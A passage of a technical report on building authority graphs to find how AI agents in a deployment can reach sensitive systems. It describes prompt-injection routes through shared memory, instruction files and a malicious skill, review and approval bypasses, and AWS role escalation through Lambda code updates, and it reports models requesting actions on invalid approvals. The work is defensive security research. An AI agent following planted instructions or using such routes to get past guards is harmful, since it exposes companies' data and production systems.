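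If the agents load F from an unreviewed branch, C can rewrite the instructions that O follows, and O can change the ticket database through T. A company could easily make this mistake, because Claude Code loads instruction files from its working directory, which may contain an unreviewed branch.

Free-text replies add the edges R→O and C→O. R can then reach the ticket database through R→O→T→S→Q, which avoids the repository. The count is lower than in the previous case, but the route to the database is much shorter. Counts also depend on how finely the reviewer divides the nodes, so which nodes are within reach matters more. A company with both weaknesses would have to fix both to protect the database.

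Production stays out of reach in all three guarded cases, but only because the search skips the edge U→M. If the search follows that edge, R reaches all 13 other nodes in each case, with B at distance 8. Before relying on the guard, someone should check that K cannot approve changes, write to M directly or switch off the protection. People also approve things carelessly, and *AuthorityLens* notes that they accept most of the permission requests coding agents show them. A reviewer should therefore report results both with review working and with it failing.

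Guarding one edge achieves little if another route bypasses it. *AuthorityLens* tested 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, against 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. For each outcome, it looked for the smallest group of participants that could cause it. A participant could be an agent, a user or a model that reviews requests.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Average participants needed |
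|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |

Codex's approval setting rules out almost nothing, but under it 279 of the 597 outcomes need a second participant. OpenCode's Plan configuration restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing but leaves it a shell, so the same outcomes remain possible without a second participant. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and only 76 outcomes remain possible. A guard therefore matters either by removing the last route to an outcome or by adding a participant to every route that needed the fewest participants.

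### Permissions needed together

Human review raises the same difficulty as group delegation. A change reaches M only if it is in U and the approver, H, accepts it. Ordinary edges to M cannot represent that both conditions are required, but leaving the edges out would hide what an attacker who controlled both U and H could do.

Researchers who study attacks on computer networks faced this problem two decades ago. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a tool that uses if-then rules with several conditions. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a service there has a flaw that allows remote takeover and the attacker can reach that service over the network. Neither condition is enough alone. The tool has 24 such rules, written in Datalog, a language for rules of this kind.

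Every edge *u*→*v* can become a rule with one condition, "if *u*, then *v*", and review becomes "if U and H, then M". (A composite edge can store the same information.) For a starting set *A*, the program applies the rules repeatedly:

- *C*₀ = *A*
- *C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ together with the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in *C*ᵢ

When a round adds nothing, the program has reached a fixed point, called the closure of *A*. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a fast way to compute it. Each rule has a counter that starts at its number of conditions and drops by one whenever the program reaches one of them. When the counter reaches zero, the program adds the rule's conclusion. With *n* nodes and *m* rules of at most *k* conditions each, the running time grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. When every rule has one condition, the closure is the set that breadth-first search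 finds.

Adding H to the safest guarded case, in which the agents load F from M and send fixed-format replies, gives these results:

| Attacker controls | Other nodes reached | Production |
|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | Out of reach |
| H | 0 | Out of reach |
| R and H | 13 | Within reach |

In an ordinary graph, every path starts at a single node, so two starting points together reach only what they reach separately. This no longer holds when a rule has several conditions. Spera proves this with three nodes, two of which lead to the third only in combination, and concludes that checking components one at a time cannot establish that the whole system is safe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old, but a company that approves agents individually can still overlook it.

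The two conditions may also have a common cause. Suppose the company lets O approve routine changes, so the rule becomes "if U and O, then M". R still reaches only four nodes if replies have a fixed format. If replies are free text, R can influence both C, which proposes the change, and O, which approves it. The rule then applies, and R reaches every node, including production. *AuthorityLens* would count O as an additional participant here because it counts each reviewer separately, whether or not they are independent.

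A reviewer may want a list of the smallest combinations of nodes that can reach production. The reviewer can easily test a given combination of *b* nodes by computing its closure, then recomputing it with each node removed in turn. Spera classifies this test as coNP-complete, which would mean it is probably very slow in the worst case. That appears to be a mistake, because the test needs only *b* + 1 runs of a fast algorithm. Listing every such combination is harder, since their number can grow exponentially.

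Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier result. These were dependencies between parts of a task, so they are weak evidence of how often permissions combine in real deployments.

Some combinations are hard to write down as rules. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that can read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts, and infers a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. A rule could represent this inference only if somebody thought of it before launch.

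### Access once gained

Breadth-first search and the fixed-point method add nodes and never remove them. They assume that someone who gains access keeps it, and that more access never makes a further step impossible. Attack-graph researchers call this assumption monotonicity. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik used it in a 2002 algorithm that links each attack step's requirements to the effects of earlier steps, and Ou and colleagues adopted it for MulVAL.

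Monotonicity mainly makes the analysis faster. Without it, an analysis may have to consider every combination of things the attacker controls. The guarded example has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations of its 14 nodes, and each new node doubles the number. A monotonic search from R adds at most 13 nodes, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. On an ordinary PC of the time, MulVAL analyzed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds.

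*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) calls the monotonicity assumption reasonable in most cases, though not always applicable. In agent deployments, tokens expire, sessions end and administrators withdraw approvals. Suppose O holds a deployment token only in the morning, and R runs only in the afternoon. A monotonic search would still connect R to whatever the token opens. That route may not work, but deleting it would be risky because someone could change the schedule. Losing access also doesn't undo what an agent has already done with it. For example, code that C wrote with K stays in the repository after K expires.

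Because the fixed-point rules are monotonic, they can miss a route that opens when something is absent. For example, the company might merge a change automatically if no approver responds within a day. The rules test only whether a condition is present, so they cannot express "no response". The cautious solution is to drop the condition and add an unguarded edge from U to M.

Testing for absence is safe after the search has finished. MulVAL first computes every access an attacker could gain, then reports those that the company's policy does not allow. A reviewer could do the same with a list of what each agent is supposed to reach. A route from R to the ticket database needs a warning, but R's influence on C through its notes does not, because it is intended.

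Ou and colleagues also used MulVAL to test the effects of undiscovered flaws by adding hypothetical flaws to its records and rerunning the analysis. Testing every pair of 20 programs on a simulated network of 1,000 machines took 273 seconds. The equivalent for an authority graph is to assume that each guard fails, first alone and then in pairs, and check which failures would expose production.

Monotonicity also reduces the computation needed for updates. A new edge can only enlarge the result, so the search can continue from where it stopped. If the new rule's conditions are unreachable, the result stays the same. Removing an edge takes more work, because a node that loses one route may still be reachable by another. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that computing the closure is equivalent to running a simple kind of Datalog program. Authority graphs can therefore use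 existing database methods for updating results after a change.

### Permissions that depend on the user

Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, share an assistant, A, that opens the calendar of whoever is using it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* represents permissions as edges from each user to their own calendar, and gives the agent its own edges so that it can act for the users. A plain search of such a graph could go from Ana to A and then to Ben's calendar, even if the calendar service would refuse the request.

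As with the intersection rule, the fix is to give each pair of agent and user its own node, such as (A, Ana) and (A, Ben). When A delegates a task for Ana to another agent, the edge goes to that agent's node for Ana.

Anything the sessions share should remain a single node. If A keeps one memory for all its users, there is a path from (A, Ana) through the memory to (A, Ben) and Ben's calendar. That path is real, because a note saved in Ana's session could influence what A does in Ben's. If a tool uses one service account for everybody, all the pairs lead to that account.

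A company with 20 agents and 5,000 employees would need up to 100,000 agent-employee pairs. A computer can search a graph of that size quickly, but people would struggle to read it. Two nodes are enough for employees with identical permissions, as with the support agents that each serve one customer.

Permissions may also depend on every agent that a request passes through. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines the tools available along a call path π = (*v*₀, …, *vₖ*) as those that every agent on it may use:

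*T*(π) = *T*(*v*₀) ∩ *T*(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ *T*(*vₖ*)

An action needs approval if any agent on the path requires it. Breadth-first search can give the wrong answer because it keeps only the first path it finds to each node. Suppose O can call C through X, which has only read access, or through Y, which has read and write access. If the search finds C through X first, it will record only read access and ignore the path through Y.

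The reviewer can solve this by searching for one tool at a time. To learn whether O can use C to write, the reviewer deletes every agent that lacks write access and searches the remaining call graph. To find paths that need no approval, the reviewer deletes the agents that require it and searches the same way. This method works only for authority passed along with calls. An agent that reads a malicious note may still act with its own permissions, so searches for that kind of influence must keep all the agents.

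### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A rule against combining two actions may apply in only one order. For example, an agent may be forbidden to send email after reading a confidential file, but not before. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* tracks such sequences in a running system by adding a node to a graph for each tool call, and clears the graph at the end of each round.

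Before launch there are no calls to record, but the reviewer can split agent C into two nodes. C₀ represents C before it has read a confidential file, and C₁ represents C afterward. Only C₀ has an edge to email. The confidential file has an edge to C₁, so a search from the file finds no route to email through C alone. The split also makes the monotonic search usable again, because neither node ever loses an edge.

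The search may still find a longer route. If C₁ can write to W, and a mail agent reads W and sends email, the file's contents can leave the company without either agent breaking the rule. To prevent this, the system would have to mark the notes in W as confidential and apply the rule to every agent that reads them. The graph would then need separate nodes for marked and unmarked notes, and for the mail agent before and after it reads marked notes. Each further yes-or-no fact about an agent's past can double its number of nodes, so this method works better for enforcing a few important rules than for tracking a complete history.

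### One graph or several

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates kinds of influence into three structures. A communication graph records who can send messages to whom. An authorization hypergraph lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers who can approve it together. An execution graph records who can request the action and whether the tool checks the approval first.

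In their example, an agent relays a claim that a $100 expense has been approved, although it hasn't. The agent that relays the claim may have no right to sign it, and the agent that requests payment may have no way to learn the truth. If *Qₓ* is the collection of signer groups that can approve action *x*, the authority cut is the size of the smallest group:

κ(*x*) = min |*Q*| for *Q* in *Qₓ*

The cut is the number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a valid approval for a false claim, assuming the signers are independent and the honest ones never sign unsupported claims. It is 1 if one signature is enough and 2 if the company needs signatures from any two of three signers.

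Zhu and colleagues tested the three structures separately. In the communication experiment, they sent the same final message by different routes, using 120 tasks and four models. None of the 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they defined as a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

In another experiment, intermediate agents could rewrite the message. Under one approval policy, switching from one route to another lowered the rate of wrongly executed actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 5. The rate rose by 6.7 points for Llama 4 Maverick and didn't change for Nemotron 3 Super. The routes differed in several ways, so the results don't establish whether longer paths are safer. They suggest each intermediate agent needs its own node, since it may change what it passes on.

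The execution experiment gave each model 240 cases with a false claim and an invalid approval:

| Model | Requested the action anyway | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column were guaranteed because the tool's code rejects invalid approvals. The requests in the middle column are a reason not to skip a guarded edge unless ordinary code enforces the guard.

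Even a reliable check verifies only the signatures on a claim, not whether the claim is true. In a test with Llama, the only model that passed the screening, the tool never acted on a false claim when too few signers were compromised and always did when enough were. The screening partly selected for the expected behavior, so the result mainly confirms that the mechanism works as designed.

Analyzing communication and authorization separately can hide a failure of the independence assumption. Suppose three review agents replace H, any two of them can approve a change, and all three read W. The authority cut is 2, but R writes to W, so a single planted note could influence all three reviewers as well as C. A fixed-point search that includes both messages and approvals finds that R alone can reach M.

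Surapani and colleagues prefer a pair of graphs. The delegation graph determines what authority is available for a tool call, and the provenance graph determines whether the content that prompted the call is allowed to trigger its use. A running system may be able to detect that a stranger's email prompted a payment request, but before launch a reviewer can record only the possible sources of such content.

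*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes AuthGraph, a defense that also compares two graphs. One specifies what the user authorized, and the other shows where the details of the agent's actions came from. A language model traces these origins, so its mistakes can affect the comparison. AuthGraph covers only single agents and could not follow a malicious instruction from R to C.

Separate graphs are easier to read, but searching each one separately misses routes that cross between them. Suppose a reviewer puts the original example's five information edges in one graph and its other ten edges in a second. From R, the information graph leads only to W and C, and the second graph leads nowhere because none of its edges starts at R. The two searches find only 2 of the 12 nodes that R can reach. To find the rest, the reviewer would have to restart each search from every node the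 other one found until neither found anything new. It is simpler to store all the edges in one graph, label each with its kind, and select a single kind only for narrower questions, such as who can send text to O.

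## Recovering the graph from source code and configuration

The 15 edges of the example deployment came from a written description. Few real deployments have a complete description, so a reviewer has to find the edges in source code, settings and infrastructure files. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can find some of them before launch.

### Where to look for each edge

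| Edges | Where a reviewer could find them |
|---|---|
| O→R, O→C | The agent program, or the agent definitions of a product such as Claude Code |
| R→W, W→C | Code or tool settings that name W |
| F→C, F→O | The agent product's loading rules and F's location |
| P→F | The repository's list of files |
| O→T | Tool-server settings |
| C→K | A secret or environment variable named in C's settings |
| P→J, J→D | The build job's configuration file |
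| T→S | The ticket server's own deployment settings |
| K→P, D→B, S→Q | Permission records at the code host, the cloud provider and the database |

The permissions in the last row are the hardest to establish from files. An infrastructure file may declare that D can write to B, but an administrator can change the live role without editing the file. For K, only the service that issued the token has a reliable record of its scope.

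*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that reads several of these sources. It parses nine formats of MCP configuration, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code and Cursor, and flags servers that have broad access to the filesystem, expose secrets or lack authentication. Other checks search code and scripts for privileges the agent's process would have, such as permission to run administrator commands without a password. Each finding suggests an edge, such as one from the agent's account to the machine's administrator account when no password is required.

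The scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10 of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues built the test set themselves from only 22 samples, so the scanner may do worse elsewhere. One of the two flaws it missed was a credential in a Markdown file, the format of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

A settings file may name a tool server without listing its tools. Agent Audit has a separate command that connects to a running server and requests its tool list, without calling any of the tools. If the company has the server's source code, it can look for the tools there, but developers register them in many ways. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which examined 200 server projects, notes that the commercial analyzer Snyk Code mainly recognizes the simplest pattern.

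In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a static scan detected nothing in seven deliberately vulnerable JavaScript servers, but the same system rated them high-risk, on average, after running them in a sandbox. A reviewer can run a server this way before launch to get some of the information that is missing from the code.

### From code to a graph

An ordinary program analyzer follows calls from one function to another. In an agent program, however, a developer may just list an agent's tools when creating the agent. The framework, a library that runs the agents, then lets the model choose among the tools, so no line of the developer's code calls a tool directly. *AgentFlow* handles this with a built-in description of what each framework does with such declarations.

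Its example program has two agents. ResearchAgent can search the web and hand work to OpsAgent, which can send email through an MCP server. The email tool's settings require approval for every use. The agents share a session, which stores their conversation history. A user asks ResearchAgent to find recent updates and notify someone by email.

The analyzer first extracts facts from the code in three steps:

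1. It recognizes framework constructs, such as the marker that turns an ordinary function into a web search tool.
2. It resolves aliases. OpsAgent's list of tools contains only the variable name send_email, so the analyzer traces that name back to its definition, where it finds the approval setting.
3. It records facts in a common format, such as Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent) and Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail). Later steps can then treat all frameworks alike.

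It then uses these facts to connect each agent to its own parts, and after that to connect the agents to one another. The result is three graphs with the same nodes:

| Graph | What an edge means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Two parts belong together | OpsAgent and its model, instructions and email tool |
| Control flow | One part may run after another | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent → approval → email tool |
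| Data flow | Information may pass from one part to another | ResearchAgent → session → OpsAgent |

The analyzer cannot predict whether ResearchAgent will hand over its work, because that depends on the model's output during the run. It therefore includes every transfer the program permits, so the graph over-approximates the behavior it covers.

Control flow starts as a set of triples (*a*, *g*, *t*), each meaning that agent *a* may pass control to *t* if guard *g* allows it. Each guarded triple becomes two edges, *a*→*g* and *g*→*t*. This can create a false path. Suppose one approval policy, *g*, covers agent *a*₁'s use of a payment tool, *t*₁, and agent *a*₂'s use of an email tool, *t*₂. The graph then also contains the path *a*₁→*g*→*t*₂, although *a*₁ has no access to email. An authority graph avoids this problem by attaching the guard to an edge from agent to tool.

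A reviewer can query the finished graphs for routes from a prompt to a sensitive tool. The query reports a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a tool *c* when all of these conditions hold:

- Information from *p* can reach *a* in the data-flow graph.
- *a* can reach *c* in the control-flow graph.
- *a* can supply the arguments that *c* receives.

In the example, ResearchAgent's instructions can influence OpsAgent, which can write the text of an email. The query as defined would report this route despite the approval rule, because it includes paths that pass through guards. A reviewer has to check separately which reported routes have guards.

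### How much the analyzer finds

*AgentFlow* covers 143 constructs in five frameworks, from 15 in CrewAI to 48 in the OpenAI Agents SDK. It compares its method with two open-source tools, Agent Wiz and Agentic Radar, on 60 projects. Both tools use static analysis of code to draw agents and their connections, according to Repello's *Agent Wiz* and SPLX's *Introducing Agentic Radar*. They mainly parse the code's syntax and, unlike AgentFlow, don't trace variable names back to their definitions.

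| Tool | Projects analyzed | Agents found in total | Median nodes | Median edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentFlow* | 59 of 60 | 738 | 17 | 28 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 of 60 | 284 | 4 | 0 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 of 60 | 149 | 2.5 | 2 |

AgentFlow finished every project except a large one, on which it ran out of time. It was the only one of the three tools to recover data-flow edges, reporting 1,222 of them. An authority graph needs these edges most when an agent can influence another without calling it. But the table counts what each tool reported, including any mistakes, so a larger number doesn't prove that a graph is more accurate.

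A manual audit gives better evidence of accuracy. The researchers ran the prompt-to-tool query on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and got 4,357 findings in 238 of them. They checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the tool at its end was less dangerous than the analyzer had assumed. For instance, 13 of these tools could only read files and 7 could only read a database. An authority graph should keep such paths, since being able to read a confidential file is also authority. By that standard, 98 of the 100 reported paths were correct.

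The researchers also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no findings, and the analyzer had missed a risk in 9 of these agents. Common causes were custom command wrappers and tools attached to an agent only at runtime. If agents without findings greatly outnumber those with findings, the missed routes could outnumber the detected ones, so the absence of a path in such a graph is weaker evidence than its presence.

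These results also come from repositories that suit the analyzer, because the researchers kept only those in which they recognized constructs from the five frameworks. A company that wrote its own code for coordinating agents would probably get worse results, and one whose agents aren't in Python could not use the current version. The analyzer also needs updates whenever a framework changes.

Speed is less of a problem. The median analysis took about 14 seconds, so a company could rerun it after every change to the program.

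### Where the recovered paths stop

The graph has six classes of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (such as tools), memory and control policies. None of them represents a credential or a cloud role.

Suppose the company had written O, R and C in one of the supported frameworks. The analyzer could recover at most seven of the 15 edges:

- O→R, O→C and O→T, from the declarations of agents and tools
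- F→C and F→O, if the code loads F as part of the agents' instructions
- R→W and W→C, if W is a memory object that the framework provides

If W is an ordinary folder, the last two may be missing as well. R might write to it with one tool while C reads it with another, and the analyzer doesn't look inside tools to see that both use the same folder.

The other eight edges involve components that have no nodes in the graph, such as K, J and D. A search from R could reach C and the tool that C uses to change the repository, but not the build job or the production bucket. A reviewer who treated this graph as the whole deployment would wrongly conclude that R cannot affect production. To continue the path, the reviewer has to add the token that C's tool uses and everything the token gives access to.

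*AgentFlow* also excludes agents that people build with little or no code, and finished products such as Claude Code. If C were Claude Code, the company would have no agent program to analyze. The reviewer would have to build that part of the graph from C's definition, settings and instruction files, and from the vendor's description of how the product uses them.

### Bills of materials for agents

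A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. Software companies use one to find out, for example, which products contain a vulnerable package. *AgentFlow* can generate a version for agents by listing the prompts, models, tools, memory and other agents connected to each agent. On 98 of 100 sampled projects, it listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. An inventory tool from Trusera listed 3,615 entries for the same sample, but no agents and no links, so a reader could not tell which agent used which component.

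Even with links, this inventory is a poor substitute for a path search. The component graph's edges have no direction, and an agent's list includes everything connected to it by any number of edges. So OpsAgent's list would include web search, even though the handoff runs only from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent.

The list also has no field for credentials. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a bill of materials that records the scope of an agent's credentials, its tools' permissions, its approval rules and how it delegates work. A company can compare two versions before a release to see whether an agent has gained authority. In a test on 13 open-source agents, the comparison correctly identified all 33 changes that the researchers introduced, such as a new tool or a missing approval rule. Each change altered the declared settings that the program compares, so the perfect score mainly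 confirms that the comparison works.

Such a document contains what somebody declared, which may be inaccurate. PocketOS, for instance, would presumably have declared that its token covered only custom domains. The two kinds of inventory are more useful together, because a reviewer can investigate any tool that AgentFlow finds but the declaration omits. However, neither inventory would reveal a token's undeclared permissions.

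### Guards and privileges in source code

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, which builds a small graph around each sensitive operation in an agent program, such as deleting a file or running a command. The graph records which inputs may influence the operation and which checks may restrict it. It can also include the privileges the operation runs with, if they are explicit in the source code.

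Cui illustrates the approach with three tools that run the same command function. The first passes the agent's input to the function. The second replaces the input with a fixed value, so the agent has no control over the command. The third accepts the agent's input but contains a check that may limit that input to an approved list. Searching only for the function's name would not distinguish the three tools.

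AgentSecGraph analyzed 67 repositories and found 23,866 sensitive operations:

| Evidence | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An input may influence the operation | 9,821 | 41.15% |
| A check may restrict it | 3,075 | 12.88% |
| Privileges it runs with | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row matters most for an authority graph. AgentSecGraph does not infer which account a program will run under or what that account may do. The same code could have access to one folder in a test and to a whole company's files in production, and the difference would lie outside the code.

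Evidence of checks was also scarce for calls to external tools. AgentSecGraph found a possible check for 1.37% of these calls, compared with 51.29% of file deletions. External calls often lead from an agent to another system, so more of them may be protected by checks in that system's code.

A check that the analysis finds may not work. AgentSecGraph labels the check's edge "may_guard" because the code contains something that looks like a restriction, but nobody has yet shown that it is sufficient.

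Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviors in 13 repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was still under review. The other 20 didn't qualify as vulnerabilities because of protections or limits on use. In nine further test cases, the full graphs preserved 91.1% of the relevant security context. A simplified version that left out inputs and checks preserved 40.0%, and the name of the operation alone preserved 20.0%. The simpler versions had no place for checks, so they necessarily missed all five checks in the sample. The comparison supports recording checks in a graph, but it doesn't measure how many checks AgentSecGraph would find in a new program.

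### Graphs built while agents run

Some information doesn't exist until the agents start working. The researchers behind Agent-BOM, the two-layer graph in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, built it for OpenClaw, an agent product that can use files, memory and email, in four steps:

1. Before or during startup, they collect the agent's prompts, tools, skills (packaged functions) and storage settings from its code and configuration.
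2. During the run, they collect logs of model calls, tool calls and file access.
3. They add recording points inside OpenClaw to capture how it assembles each prompt and how the model's output affects later steps.
4. They join all of this into one graph.

In one staged attack, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule in long-term memory, retrieved it in a later session and deleted the workspace. Agent-BOM connected the attacker's message to the deletion across both sessions, but the complete path was available only after the deletion. Source code could have shown that the agent was able to save memories and run commands, but not that its memory contained this command.

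Another staged attack used a weather skill whose code secretly read private files and sent them elsewhere. A reviewer could have found that code and should have rejected the skill before the agent used it. The later record also showed that the agent had chosen the skill and that the data had left the machine, which is valuable to an investigator.

The researchers constructed all four attacks in their evaluation, so the results don't show how often Agent-BOM would miss a real one. It could miss an attack if, for example, a product doesn't record its memory use or messages between agents, which would leave gaps in the graph.

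SEAgent, the access control system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026), builds a graph during each round and can use it to block individual actions. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to it against a set of rules. One rule blocks paths from a tool that returns unchecked outside content to a tool that can make a sensitive change.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. SEAgent wrongly blocked 5.13% of ordinary tasks that needed three or more tools, and none that needed one or two. The researchers wrote the rules for the kinds of attack they tested. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so it might not stop a new kind of attack.

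SEAgent can check the actual arguments of a call, such as the address on an email, which a reviewer cannot know in advance. But it can miss connections across rounds that a prelaunch graph would show. If R saves a malicious note in W during one round and C reads it in the next, nothing in the new graph connects C's action to R, because SEAgent clears its graph between rounds, keeps a separate memory for each agent and has no node for W.

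The rules and the labels they depend on, such as "unchecked" or "sensitive", exist before launch. For SEAgent, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. A reviewer could apply the same rules to an authority graph, where the rule about outside content would match the path from R's web pages to C's changes in the repository. Blocking every match would be too strict, because many paths would carry only harmless notes. The reviewer could instead use the matches to decide where to place guards, and use SEAgent to check individual calls.

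## What identity and cloud graph tools compute for agents

A source-code analyzer can trace a path from the coding subagent C to the tool that changes the repository, but the code doesn't show what C's token K gives access to. Security teams already have tools for this later part of the path, which read the permission records of live systems, such as a company's directory and cloud accounts, and search them for paths. Some of these tools now include AI agents, but mostly as another kind of account.

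### BloodHound and OpenGraph

BloodHound splits the work between collectors and a path engine. A collector reads the permissions in one system and writes them to a file as nodes and edges. The engine loads files from several collectors and finds paths through the combined graph.

OpenGraph is BloodHound's format for data from systems it didn't originally cover. BloodHound checks that an uploaded file is well formed and has the required fields, as SpecterOps explains, but it doesn't check whether the edges are true. People can write these files by hand, so a company could graph the example deployment in BloodHound before building any of it.

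According to SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Overview*, users can query an upload on its own in Cypher, a language for searching graphs, but BloodHound's path finder works only after someone installs a second file, a definition schema that fits the data. The schema lists the kinds of node and edge and marks each edge kind as traversable or not. All edges of one kind share that setting (SpecterOps), and the path finder follows only traversable edges.

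A guarded edge therefore needs its own kind, such as "merge after review". Setting that kind to non-traversable gives the results when review works, and setting it to traversable gives the results when review fails. A path search also can't require two conditions at once, so whoever supplies the data has to compute composite edges beforehand.

### What the Entra Agents extension covers

SpecterOps announced an extension for Microsoft's agent products on July 28, 2026. It belongs to BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial edition, and Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, describes it as a preview. Shamir lists what it includes and what it leaves out:

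| Area | Included | Left out so far |
|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | Blueprints, blueprint principals, agent identities, their owners and administrators | None listed |
| Copilot Studio | Agents, their owners, who may invoke them, use of the maker's credentials | None listed |
| Power Automate | Flows and the child flows they start | Permission only to run a flow |
| Connections | Which agents and flows use them | Who shares them, and which identities they give access to |
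| Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building agents | Projects, roles assigned at account level | Agents and their identities, project-level roles, connections inside projects, links between agents |

In "on behalf of" mode, an agent acts with the caller's own permissions. The extension draws an acts-as edge only when the collector confirms that the agent uses a different credential mode, such as maker credentials. It draws no edge when the mode is unknown. Shamir's reason is that an attack graph is useful only if its builders can defend what each edge means.

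That rule makes sense for a security team with thousands of paths to investigate, since every false one wastes time. It is less suitable for approving a launch. Suppose an employee shares a connection to the finance database with a colleague. The graph may show which flows use the connection, but not that the colleague can use it too. A search for a path from the colleague to the database then finds nothing, and the reviewer can't tell whether the colleague has no access or the graph doesn't record it.

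Leaving out the edge in "on behalf of" mode can also hide a route. The caller gains nothing from such an agent, but somebody else might. Suppose a co-author changes the instructions of an expenses agent, and the finance director then uses it. The agent follows the co-author's instructions with the director's permissions. To show this, the graph needs an edit edge from the co-author to the agent and an edge from the agent to the account of each person who uses it. Shamir discusses the power of co-authors, but the list of what the extension models includes only owners and people who may invoke an agent.

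A company could keep both kinds of result by adding a "may act as" edge kind for the unconfirmed cases. The security team would leave it non-traversable for daily work, and a reviewer would make it traversable before a launch. The gaps may take a while to close. SpecterOps's summaries of BloodHound releases up to November 19, 2026, describe several additions to the GitHub collector but none to the Entra Agents extension.

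### How AWSHound turns policies into edges

Cloud permissions are harder to convert into edges because whether one action is allowed can depend on several documents. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes an open-source collector for Amazon Web Services (AWS) that evaluates these documents before it draws an edge. AWS has a simulator, but each call tests only one action by one principal (a user or role). Finding a chain across dozens of accounts that way would take too many calls.

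For each principal, AWSHound works through these steps:

1. It combines every action that the principal's own policies and its groups' policies allow. One allow is enough.
2. It removes actions outside the permissions boundary, a document that sets the most a principal may do but grants nothing.
3. It applies the organization's service control policies. An action must survive at the root of the organization, in each unit below it and in the account.
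4. It removes any action that one of these layers denies. A single unconditional deny outweighs every allow.
5. It checks the policy attached to the resource, if that type of resource has one.

The first four steps give the set of permitted actions *E*:

*E* = (*A* ∩ *B* ∩ *S*root ∩ *S*unit ∩ *S*account) \ *D*

Here *A* is the combined allows, *B* the boundary, each *S* the actions permitted at one level of the organization, and *D* the denied actions. The fifth step depends on the resource and on whether it belongs to the principal's account:

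| Resource | Same account | Different accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Role that the principal wants to assume | Both sides must allow it | Both sides must allow it |
| S3 bucket (file storage) | Either side is enough | Both sides must allow it |
| Lambda function (a program AWS runs on demand) | Either side is enough | Both sides must allow it |

A deny in either the identity policy or the resource policy still overrides an allow. Where an allow in either policy is enough, a permissions boundary may restrict an agent less than it seems to. *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* (Dahan, 2022) covers an AWS conference session that explained how resource policies can bypass boundaries. For example, if a bucket's policy names an agent's role, the agent may still be able to access the bucket even if the role's boundary omits it.

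### The ci-deploy-role example

SpecterOps illustrates the boundary step with a deployment role called ci-deploy-role. Its policy allows three actions on every resource:

*A* = {create function, update function code, pass role}

Passing a role means assigning it to a service, which then runs with that role's permissions. With these three actions, ci-deploy-role could create a Lambda function, assign it a powerful role called lambda-admin-role, and run any code under that role. A tool that read only this policy would report an escalation.

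The role also has a boundary:

*B* = {create function, update function code, create log group, write log events}

*A* ∩ *B* = {create function, update function code}

The boundary does not allow passing a role, so AWSHound draws no edge for it, and the apparent escalation is absent from the graph. No policy document contains a deny, so the result is easy to miss when reading them. Adding one line to the boundary to allow role passing would restore the edge.

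The boundary doesn't close every route to lambda-admin-role, because ci-deploy-role can still update the code of any function. If a function already runs as lambda-admin-role, ci-deploy-role can replace its code, and the new code will have that role's permissions the next time the function runs. SpecterOps calls this combination one of the shortest routes in AWS from deploying code to taking over a role. AWSHound has an edge for each step, AWS_CanUpdateLambdaCode and AWS_RunsAs, so a search would find the route wherever such a function exists.

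The same question applies to the deployment role D in the example. A reviewer who confirmed that D couldn't assign new roles would still need to know which functions D could change and which identity each one runs as.

### Conditions that nobody can check offline

Some policies apply only under conditions that don't exist until somebody makes a request, such as the caller's network address or whether the caller used multi-factor authentication. AWSHound treats these conditions as unknown, and its rule favors the attacker:

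| Statement | If the condition is unknown |
|---|---|
| Allow | AWSHound keeps it |
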